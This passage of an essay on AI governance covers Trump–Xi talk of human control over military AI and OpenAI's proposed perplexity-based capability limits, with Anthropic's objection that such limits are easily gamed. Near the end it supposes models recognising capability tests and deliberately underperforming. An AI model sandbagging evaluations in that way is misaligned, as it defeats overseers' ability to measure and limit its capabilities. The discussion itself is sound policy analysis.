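Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not describe them (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America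 reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a rule would not have prevented the mistake over the cargo ship, because humans were involved throughout and most of them believed the chatbot.

The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after some messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. The hotline reduced the danger of misunderstanding but did not limit weapons. SALT I, which did, came nine years later, and a similar delay would matter much more for AI.

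### Limits proposed by companies

The most specific recent proposal for a limit comes from a company. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then

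perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right continuation a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A better model might give it a one-in-five chance and have a perplexity of 5, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they want to keep building more capable AI but also "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

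Unlike a cap on operations, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken as training methods become more efficient, because perplexity measures the result of training. Developers can also watch perplexity fall while they train a model and stop before it reaches the limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

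Kaplan's objection is strong, but it applies to perplexity on its own, and Pachocki proposed perplexity as only part of the basis for a limit. A set of tests would be harder to get around, as long as the models didn't recognise the tests and deliberately underperform. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the companies would enforce the limits, and an agreement between American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. With Chinese models only months behind, the American companies would soon have to give up either the limits or their lead.
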